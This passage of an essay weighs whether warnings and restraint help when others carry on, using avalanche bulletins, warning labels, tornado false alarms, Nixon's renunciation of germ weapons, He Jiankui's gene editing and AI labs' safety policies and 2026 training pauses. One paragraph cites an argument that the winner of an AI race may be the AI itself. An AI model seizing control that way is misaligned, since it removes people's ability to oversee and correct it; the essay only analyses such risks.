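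Johnson and colleagues describe two later experiments that tested the cues on people who had not had an accident. Furman and colleagues (2010) asked 266 students on introductory avalanche courses how likely they would be to ski a particular slope on each of six imaginary days in the mountains. Marengo and colleagues (2017) ran a similar experiment with 376 people in Italy. In both experiments, the forecast danger rating affected the answers most. Furman and colleagues also found that five of McCammon's six cues made people more willing to ski, while the sixth, the presence of both men and women, made no difference.

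These results count against the futility claim, because the danger rating is the part of the decision that the forecaster supplies. But the participants only had to say what they would do, and Furman's participants were taking a safety course at the time. People may find it easier to turn down an imaginary slope than a real one with fresh snow.

*Risk Management Trends in U.S. Backcountry Avalanche Accidents* (McCammon and McNeil, 2024) cites a conservative estimate that winter use of the American backcountry has grown about eightfold since 1995. The number of avalanche deaths has stayed roughly the same over that period. If the estimate is right, the risk of death per visit has fallen to about an eighth of what it was. Researchers credit better equipment, better forecasts and more education, but the trend can't show how much each contributed. The risk may also have fallen because newcomers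 prefer gentler slopes.

McCammon and McNeil studied 240 fatal accidents involving skiers and snowboarders since 1974, and found none in which the party had followed the standard safety advice without a mistake. They think this is evidence that the advice saves lives, but it is weak evidence because the advice has eight parts and few people follow all of them perfectly. If only one party in 200 did, 240 accidents would include about one such party on average even if the advice were worthless. Investigators also find mistakes more easily when they know how the trip ended.

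McCammon and McNeil also found that over 90 per cent of the accident parties that were actively managing their risk were on slopes of the kind that the forecast had rated most dangerous. The figure could be that high even if trained skiers mostly avoided those slopes, because avalanches are far more common there. If a trip there were 100 times as likely to end in an accident as a trip elsewhere, those slopes would account for about 92 per cent of accidents even if only one trip in ten went there. McCammon and McNeil are more worried that the proportion has been rising. Trained skiers may have become overconfident, as they fear, or forecasters may have become better at identifying the dangerous slopes.

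### Noticing, understanding and complying

Labels on products are easier to study than avalanche bulletins, because researchers can put a warning on some bottles and leave it off others. Argo and Main (2004) combined 72 results from 39 papers in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, and found that conspicuous labels work better. They distinguished five things a label might do, from attracting attention to changing behaviour. Purmehdi (2016), in *Two Essays on Customer Protection Initiatives*, measured the same five effects with 243 results from 66 papers. He also separated labels that ask people to cut down or stop from those that ask them to use a product safely. The published version, *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017), gives the same averages:

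| Effect of the label | Labels asking people to cut down or stop | Labels asking people to use the product safely |
|---|---|---|
| People notice it | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| They understand it | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| They remember it | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| They judge the product differently | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| They change their behaviour | 0.18 | 0.39 |

These figures are correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Suppose half of a group see a label, and half of the whole group behave safely. A correlation of 0.18 then means that 59 per cent of those who saw the label behave safely, compared with 41 per cent of those who didn't. With a correlation of 0.39, it is roughly 70 per cent compared with 30 per cent.

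Purmehdi suggests that people follow safe-use labels more because the precaution requires little sacrifice and prevents an immediate injury. People can still clean an oven while wearing gloves, whereas giving up cigarettes is hard and protects against a disease that may come decades later or not at all. Advice to stay off a steep bowl falls between the two, because following it spoils the day's skiing but prevents an immediate danger.

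On average, labels do change behaviour, and a warning can be worth giving even if many people notice it, understand it and ignore it. But the effect varies widely. Purmehdi calculates that a single study of behaviour could plausibly find a correlation anywhere from −0.30 to 0.88, so some labels may lead more people to defy the advice than to follow it.

The behaviour figures are also generous, because they include studies that measured intentions, such as whether smokers meant to quit. People may not act on those intentions. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use*, a review of earlier reviews, describes one that linked compulsory alcohol warnings to changes in what people intended to drink but not in what they drank. The earlier review had a high risk of bias, but another, for the Canadian health department, also found little evidence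 that warnings changed how much people drank.

Reviews of other warnings reach different conclusions about how well they work. Green and Armstrong (2012), in *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising*, found no evidence that consumers benefit from such disclaimers. Popova, Massey and Giordano (2024), in *Warning Labels as a Public Health Intervention*, are more positive about warnings on cigarette packets. They say research has established that these work best when they give information about health effects, with pictures and without branding. The two conclusions are compatible, because small print at the end of an advertisement is a very different warning from a picture on a packet that a smoker handles every day.

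Other people's presence seems to affect how people respond to warning labels too. In an experiment Purmehdi describes, a silent companion in the room changed whether people complied with a warning. The average correlation for such social influences was 0.33, but this is based on only five results and 358 participants. In the avalanche records, trained parties took more risks after meeting other people, so the presence of others doesn't always make people more careful.

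### Do repeated warnings lose their force?

Even people who respond to a first warning may ignore the twentieth. Purmehdi looked for such a decline in the label studies and concluded that labels had worked equally well throughout the period. However, his best estimate is that the correlation fell by 0.0052 a year, though the fall isn't statistically significant. Over the three decades the studies cover, it would come to about 0.16, a large part of the average effect. The data fit a serious decline about as well as no decline.

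Tornado warnings are a harder test, because about 75 per cent of those in the United States are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used regional differences in the false alarm rate to explain casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They found strong evidence that false alarms lead to more deaths. Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor, for *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, that a tornado is more likely to kill people where the false alarm rate is above average.

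Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern states and found no such effect on what people said they did. Neither the number of warnings in a county nor its actual false alarm rate predicted whether people reported taking shelter. Residents had little idea what the rate was, and those who thought it was high were, if anything, more likely to say they protected themselves.

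Both results could be right. People may truthfully say they take shelter but do so more slowly after many false alarms, and a few minutes' delay could cause deaths without showing up in a survey. Or places with many false alarms may differ in some other way that makes tornadoes deadlier there. Researchers can adjust for such differences only if someone has measured them. The casualty study has the better outcome measure, since the number of deaths doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but it can't show directly that people had stopped heeding warnings.

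Neither study shows that frequent false alarms make warnings useless. Black and Ashley (2011) summarise research which found that tornado warnings given up to about 15 minutes ahead reduce casualties. Deaths fell most with 10 to 15 minutes' notice. With longer notice there were more deaths than with no warning, possibly because people decide the warning was a false alarm when no tornado appears.

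A forecaster can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but she will miss more tornadoes. Suppose she now warns of 80 tornadoes out of 100, and 40 per cent of the people in danger take shelter when she does. If she warns of only 60, the share who take shelter has to rise above 53 per cent for more people to be safe than before. The evidence that false alarms lead to deaths is a reason to consider the change, but it doesn't show that the response would improve by that much.

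A correct avalanche warning can look like a false alarm. If each party that skis a bowl has a 1 per cent chance of setting off a slide, about 99 parties in 100 will ski it without one. Many of them will decide that the forecaster was too cautious, and others will see their tracks. Johnson and colleagues call avalanche terrain a "wicked learning environment" because people can make the same bad decision for years without finding out that it was bad. Experience may make skiers more likely to ignore the bulletin even if every rating in it is correct.

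### Advice for people who will carry on

Skiers have long heard that they shouldn't travel alone in avalanche terrain, yet solo travelers have consistently accounted for about one in five of the fatal accidents that McCammon and McNeil studied. They propose also advising people who will go alone anyway to choose safer terrain, tell someone their plan and carry a transceiver, the radio device that rescuers use to find a buried person.

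Purmehdi's comparison of safe-use labels with labels asking people to cut down or stop gives a rough idea of when such advice would prevent more harm than telling people not to go. If the two correlations for behaviour measured the extra people persuaded, safe-use labels would persuade 39 people to use the product safely for every 18 whom the other labels persuaded to stop. Safe-use labels would then prevent more harm if safe use removed more than 46 per cent (18/39) of the harm that stopping would remove.

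This comparison is only suggestive, because the labels were on different products. Most safe-use labels were on things like household chemicals, while the others were mainly on cigarettes and alcohol, which are addictive. A smoker might ignore advice on smoking more safely just as readily as advice to quit. To find out, researchers would have to test both kinds of advice on the same people's habits and measure the harm as well as the number who complied.

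Skiing one at a time may prevent less harm than it seems to. It leaves the others free to dig, but about half of recent victims died of injuries, often from hitting trees or rocks, and digging cannot save someone already killed that way. Groups also find the advice hard to follow. In the decade before 2020, the avalanche caught just one person in only 50 to 60 per cent of the fatal accidents to groups that were managing their risk. In the rest, some skiers had misjudged where it was safe to wait, and others apparently wanted to stay close to their friends. McCammon and McNeil count 43 deaths from such lapses.

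The record of fatal accidents leaves out groups that went one at a time and lost nobody, so those deaths don't show that the advice fails. They do suggest that a forecaster should explain where to wait and how groups usually go wrong, and shouldn't assume that everyone who agrees to go one at a time will manage it.

### Who would have gone anyway

Even a complete count of trips wouldn't show whom a warning had influenced. Suppose 100 skiers read the bulletin and 42 of them then ski the bowl. Most of the 42 might have gone anyway, but the bulletin may have provoked a few. Some of the 58 who stay off might have stayed off without it. Nobody can observe the same skier on the same morning both with and without the warning, and he may not know what he would have done otherwise.

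An experiment can answer part of the question. If 42 of 100 skiers who have seen the bulletin go, compared with 50 in a similar group who haven't, the bulletin has reduced the number by eight. But the experiment doesn't show whether it persuaded ten people to stay away and provoked two into going, or persuaded 28 and provoked 20. In the first case, the bulletin does harm overall only if, on average, each person it provokes adds more than five times the risk that each person it persuades avoids. In the second case, the threshold is 1.4 times.

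Comparing deaths in the two groups would avoid this problem, since the totals would reflect everyone whom the bulletin persuaded or provoked, but deaths are too rare for this to work. If a bulletin prevents 0.08 deaths for every 1,000 readers, as in the example, the expected difference in a one-day trial with 10,000 skiers in each group is less than one death. Few forecasters would agree to hide a warning from half of their readers, either. It would be more reasonable to vary the wording at random, for example by giving only half of the readers the fallback advice, and count how many from each half go onto steep slopes.

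## Three cases of restraint while others carried on

Nobody can randomly assign governments or companies to hold back while their rivals carry on, so the evidence about such restraint comes from single cases. These show what happened after somebody held back, but not what would have happened otherwise. Germ weapons, gene-edited babies and artificial intelligence are useful cases because in each, people could predict that someone less careful would go ahead.

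### The United States gives up germ weapons

By 1969, the United States had spent 25 years developing biological weapons. The programme had only just reached fruition when President Richard Nixon ended it, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. On 25 November he renounced biological weapons that kill or incapacitate, and the following February he also renounced toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Over the next three years the country destroyed its entire stockpile, though it continued research on defences.

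Scientists had urged Nixon to give up biological weapons. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson argued to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that the country gained little from them because it already had nuclear weapons, and that perfecting a cheap weapon of mass destruction would show poorer states how to make one. Nixon's public reason was that biological weapons are unpredictable and could start uncontrollable epidemics.

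The Soviet Union was the country most likely to carry on. It had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s, and the United States couldn't see inside its laboratories. In 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet government then secretly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug maker. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed tainted meat, and Moscow didn't admit the truth until 1992.

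Anyone who predicted in 1969 that the Soviet Union would carry on was right. But historians usually judge that the United States gave up little security, because it kept its nuclear weapons. If germ weapons added almost nothing to nuclear weapons, the United States was better off giving them up whatever the Soviet Union did, just as an airline with cheap screening should screen whether or not its rival does. Glover's example of a state that might be destroyed if it disarmed alone doesn't apply, since the United States gave up only one kind of weapon.

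The decision also had unintended consequences, which Jonathan Tucker of the Monterey Institute of International Studies examined in the journal International Security. When a country renounces a weapon, the other side may not believe it. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's announcement was a cover story. A government that holds back partly to reassure its rival has to give the rival some way to check.

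The case counts against the release claim, because the prediction that the Soviet Union would cheat gave the United States no good reason to keep its own germ weapons. It gives the selection claim some support, since the less scrupulous side ended up with far more germ weapons. But it is hard to see what the Soviet Union gained, and the best-known victims of its programme were its own citizens. American research on defences fits the added-need claim, because a vaccine is more useful against a rival who cheats.

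One case can't show what the Soviet Union would have done if Nixon had kept the weapons. It might have built just as many, or more. The case also doesn't show that restraint requires little sacrifice from a state without nuclear weapons, or from a company with no alternative to its main product.

### He Jiankui and the conditions he thought he had met

Scientists who edit the genes of a human embryo also change the genes that any resulting child may pass on. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit on gene editing said it would be irresponsible to use the technique to make babies until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. In 2017, a committee of the American National Academies said that clinical trials might one day be permissible under strict conditions, including a serious disease to prevent, no reasonable alternative, good evidence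 from earlier research and close oversight.

Neither group could enforce its advice. The gene-editing tool CRISPR was cheap and many laboratories knew how to use it, so it was easy to predict that somebody would ignore the advice.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. The girls' father had HIV, and He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5, which the virus normally uses to enter cells. He had read the guidance and reportedly believed that his experiment met the 2017 conditions. He and some colleagues had also written their own ethical principles for such work, which a journal published that month and later retracted.

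He interpreted the conditions very generously. The embryos had no disease, and clinics can already keep a father's HIV from reaching a child by washing the sperm, so there was a reasonable alternative. He also worked largely in secret, which is hard to reconcile with close oversight.

The committee had faced the same choice as the avalanche forecaster deciding whether to add "unless you have good grounds for thinking it safe" to her bulletin. It listed conditions instead of saying "never", which gave He something to cite. But a flat ban might not have stopped him either, since Chinese rules from 2003 already forbade gene editing of embryos for reproduction. If the conditions did harm, they probably did so by helping him feel justified in doing what he already wanted to do.

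The guidance was more useful afterwards. He presented his work at a second summit in Hong Kong, and within days the summit's organisers called the work irresponsible. They said it lacked an adequate medical need, was poorly designed, fell below ethical standards for protecting participants and was not transparent. These faults closely match the earlier conditions. He couldn't plead ignorance of the standard, because he claimed to have met it. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him three million yuan. The court also found that he and his colleagues had forged ethical review documents.

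This counts against the futility claim, because the advice He ignored still helped others judge him. They could have condemned him without it, but a standard set before the event is harder to dismiss as one his critics invented for the occasion.

The case also poses a problem for the selection claim. Careful scientists held back and left He the chance to be first, which usually brings great fame in science. But that fame depends on other scientists, and they refused to honour him. Careless people gain less from other people's caution when the careful can withhold the reward.

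Few people seem to have used He Jiankui's experiment as an excuse for their own. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to implant edited embryos too, but he isn't known to have done so. Nobody can count the scientists the guidance held back, because people who decide against an experiment seldom announce it. We also can't tell from this case how many people might have done the same thing in secret, since He publicised his experiment.

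### What OpenAI may do if a rival is careless

AI companies have written predictions about careless rivals into their own safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, describes the safeguards the company requires for models that could help to cause severe harm. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that a rival has released such a model without comparable safeguards, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires for that kind of danger. OpenAI was blunter when it announced the change, writing that "we may adjust our requirements." Fortune (2025) reported that the line drew criticism.

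OpenAI attached conditions. It must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, remain more protective than the rival, and share information to show that it is.

These conditions make the clause much narrower than the release claim. OpenAI can lower its safeguards only after it confirms that a rival has been careless, not because it expects one to be. A skier following the same rule could ski the bowl only after seeing the other three parties go and then satisfying himself that his own party would add little to the danger.

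OpenAI could remain safer than its rival and still raise the overall risk. Suppose the rival's system has a 4 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and OpenAI's has an independent chance of 1 per cent with its normal safeguards and 3 per cent with weaker ones. Weakening the safeguards raises the chance of at least one disaster from about 5 per cent to about 6.9 per cent. That would fail the condition about overall risk if OpenAI regarded a rise of nearly two percentage points as meaningful.

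The chances may not be separate, though. If the only danger is from criminals who would otherwise use the rival's system, weaker safeguards at OpenAI might add almost no risk. This is the replacement argument again, and as with the chemist's job, it works only if the replacement is really available. OpenAI makes this judgement itself, and a company that wants to release its product has a motive to conclude that the replacement is available.

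If every developer adopted the clause and obeyed it, the most careless company could lead all the others to lower their safeguards close to its level, though not below it. The condition about overall risk is the main protection against this, so it matters a lot how strictly OpenAI applies it.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this commitment implied a pause if the measures weren't ready. However, a footnote in later versions allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent protection.

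Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, no longer contains the pledge. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would be less able to study how to make AI safe. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported.

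This is the selection claim, which depends on how far the careful company would fall behind and how dangerous the others are. Anthropic gives no figures for either. It says the situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI's clause requires confirmation that a rival has been careless, whereas Anthropic changed its policy based on a prediction.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. Its tests could no longer show that the risk of a model helping someone make biological weapons was low, but they couldn't show that it was high either, so it was hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. Governments had moved slowly, and one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the strictest protections. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that it isn't currently possible to secure a model against theft by the most capable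 states.

If Anthropic could not build such security, it would be excused from doing so, but not from pausing until someone could, because pausing is possible. Its case against the pledge therefore depends on the claim that a pause would do harm. The difficulty of the safeguards only makes it more likely that the pledge would have required a pause.

Williams and Freund describe a better reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to deny that its models had become dangerous, because admitting it would have triggered very expensive precautions or even a pause. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and can say that a risk is high without having to stop work.

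### What remains of the pledge

Anthropic kept some commitments that depend on its rivals. If it has a clear lead in building a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress into a single year, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop delaying if it no longer considers its lead significant. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and it has yet to match them. If only one competitor finds a better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay. Version 3.4, from July 2026, still listed an appendix of commitments about competitors.

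On paper, this is close to the position of Goodin's willing porter. But Anthropic needs strong evidence that *all* the relevant competitors are careful. If there are five, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of being careful and able to prove it, the chance that all five are is only about 59 per cent. One careless company can release Anthropic from a commitment like this, unless Anthropic has a clear lead.

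Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has also reversed its starting point. Under the old policy, it started with strict requirements and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. Now it starts with weaker requirements and raises them if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. The two policies could lead to the same behaviour if Anthropic knew exactly what its rivals were doing. But companies keep secrets, so Anthropic often won't know, and its starting point will then determine which requirements it follows.

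They also worry that Anthropic won't cause the same alarm by admitting a high risk in a report and justifying going ahead. A pause would have been a credible sign that it thought the danger serious. Other companies, they fear, may treat the change as permission to weaken their own promises. They argue that if Anthropic really thinks the problem is one of collective action, it should push harder for regulation. It could also have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum budget for safety work or board approval before deploying the most capable models.

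Even so, Williams and Freund became more positive about the new policy as they studied it. They note that Anthropic hasn't lowered its existing protections, and they think it's better for the company to be honest than to leave in place a promise it won't follow. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

That resembles the case for Professor Procrastinate to decline the book review. If Anthropic was never going to pause, other people are better off knowing that, because they might otherwise have relied on the pledge. But Anthropic could have paused, just as the professor could have written the review. The argument shows that the company should be honest about what it will do, but not whether it ought to do something better.

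### Do the rivals want to slow down?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, argued in a July 2025 interview that the AI race isn't mainly a problem of coordination, because too many of the people involved want to race. In the interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said that some of them don't believe in the risks, and that others may be happy to accept a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world for a 10 per cent chance of building the most successful business in history. Many people imagine instead that every company would like to go slowly and hurries only because the others do. Karnofsky agrees that joining the race in that situation would be wrong in the way that littering is.

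He argues that if Anthropic withdrew, such people would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and could recruit more easily. He expects that progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his worries left the industry. He also doesn't think his own choice is evidence of what the others will choose, since they don't reason as he does. The ten chemists who could fill the weapons post, by contrast, all reasoned alike.

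Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has a large financial interest in concluding that a responsible person may work there. That is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

If Karnofsky is right, it is harder to see what Anthropic's conditional commitments can achieve. An offer to be careful if everyone else is careful appeals to rivals who would rather slow down together, but means little to a rival who wants to race anyway. Anthropic explains its policy by citing a "collective action problem", which sounds more like the situation Karnofsky says doesn't exist, unless it means only that no company can make the world safe alone. Karnofsky thinks the risk can become really low only if governments make everyone follow the same rules. He still sees a point in caution until then, and wants leading companies to develop safety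 measures so cheap that even unworried rivals will adopt them.

Karnofsky's two kinds of racer call for different responses. One is reckless: he knows about the danger and accepts it on everyone's behalf, so he would learn nothing new from a warning. The other is closer to negligent, because he doesn't believe in the danger, and better evidence might change his mind. The case for continuing to warn them depends partly on how many there are of each, which Karnofsky can't say.

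The opposite view appeared in Time in 2023, two years before his interview. In an ordinary arms race, somebody can get ahead and win, but the winner of a race to build advanced AI may be the AI itself. A better comparison is a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully. But one person thinks Bob might run, and that she could run more carefully than he would, so she runs.

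Whether she should run depends on what she loses by coming second. Suppose that Bob is certain to run and has a 30 per cent chance of breaking the ice. If she runs too, she adds a separate 20 per cent chance, so the chance that the ice holds falls from 70 to 56 per cent. Arriving first is worth 1, arriving second is worth s, and falling in is worth 0. If she runs, she has an even chance of arriving first. Walking is then better when

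0.7s > 0.56 × (1 + s)/2

which means that s must be more than two thirds. If falling in is as bad as arriving first is good, and so worth −1, walking is better whenever s is more than one third. Even if Bob is certain to run, then, she may do better to walk.

Karnofsky could reply that coming second is worth very little if Bob will use the riches to harm everyone. That may be true of some rivals. But talking to Bob is still possible, and the essay in Time lists ways to do more than talk, such as making commitments that others can observe and lobbying governments for rules. Karnofsky is more pessimistic about voluntary agreements, but he also sees a need for rules.

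### Pauses in 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic paused part of their training in the summer of 2026, so neither treated its rivals' progress as a reason never to stop. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs had endorsed slower development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). A few days later, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) noted that putting this into practice would be harder.

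Karnofsky had predicted that rivals would welcome Anthropic's withdrawal as a chance to win, but their leaders said that they wanted to go more slowly too. This is some evidence against his view, though they gave up very little by saying so. To test the prediction, a company has to slow down while others watch, as Fudenberg and Koh's model of the race would also suggest.

Anthropic held back on a small scale. On 30 November it announced that it was delaying pre-training of its next model until at least January to address safety and security concerns (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). Pre-training is the long, expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that the delay would last at least six weeks and that no safety incident had caused it. Anthropic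 had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and was moving more than a hundred other employees. It would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. But smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

Anthropic had refused to promise a pause, but it did pause, at least partly. This weakens the futility claim, because the company was evidently willing to act on a safety concern while its rivals carried on. The pause doesn't show that the old pledge was unnecessary, because a company that accepts a six-week delay may still refuse a two-year one.

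The delay may not have hurt Anthropic much either. The company had gone public less than two weeks earlier. A longer Chinese version of the same report, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, notes that its shares rose by 16 per cent on the day of the announcement. But a broker also began recommending the shares that day and they joined a major index, so nobody can say how investors would have reacted to the delay alone. The journalist Reed Albergotti argued that slowing down suits the labs because each new model costs far more than the last.

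Some critics suspect a different motive. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to get rules that would protect it from competitors. On the other side, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denies that the industry needs to slow down, and his company would sell fewer chips if it did. People on both sides stand to gain from their positions, so their motives don't settle which side is right.

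OpenAI's leaders replied to Anthropic within hours. They proposed adjustable limits on how far AI systems may surpass human intelligence. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before moving up a level. But the leaders didn't explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's researchers also wanted common safety rules for the industry, because more careful companies would otherwise lose to competitors who ignored the risks.

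Even rivals who want to slow down together may not be legally allowed to agree to it. Competition law forbids many agreements between companies to hold back their products, and OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. One sentence was enough to clear up the misunderstanding for Goodin's porters, but AI companies may need a law before they can safely say it.

Amodei drew this conclusion in November, arguing that only legislation could ensure widespread compliance. He proposed compulsory testing, independent assessors inside the companies and limits on how fast the most capable models may develop. He expects some companies won't restrain themselves voluntarily, and infers that the rules should be stronger. That is close to the added-need claim, and it starts from the same prediction Anthropic used in February to justify dropping its pledge.

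Nobody yet knows whether other developers will slow down after the delay. If they don't, they may be the committed racers whom Karnofsky describes, or they may have thought six weeks was too short to justify a response. If they do, they may be responding to Anthropic, to the threat of regulation or to problems with their own models. We can't tell which explanation is right from one company's delay, especially when most of the information about it comes from that company.
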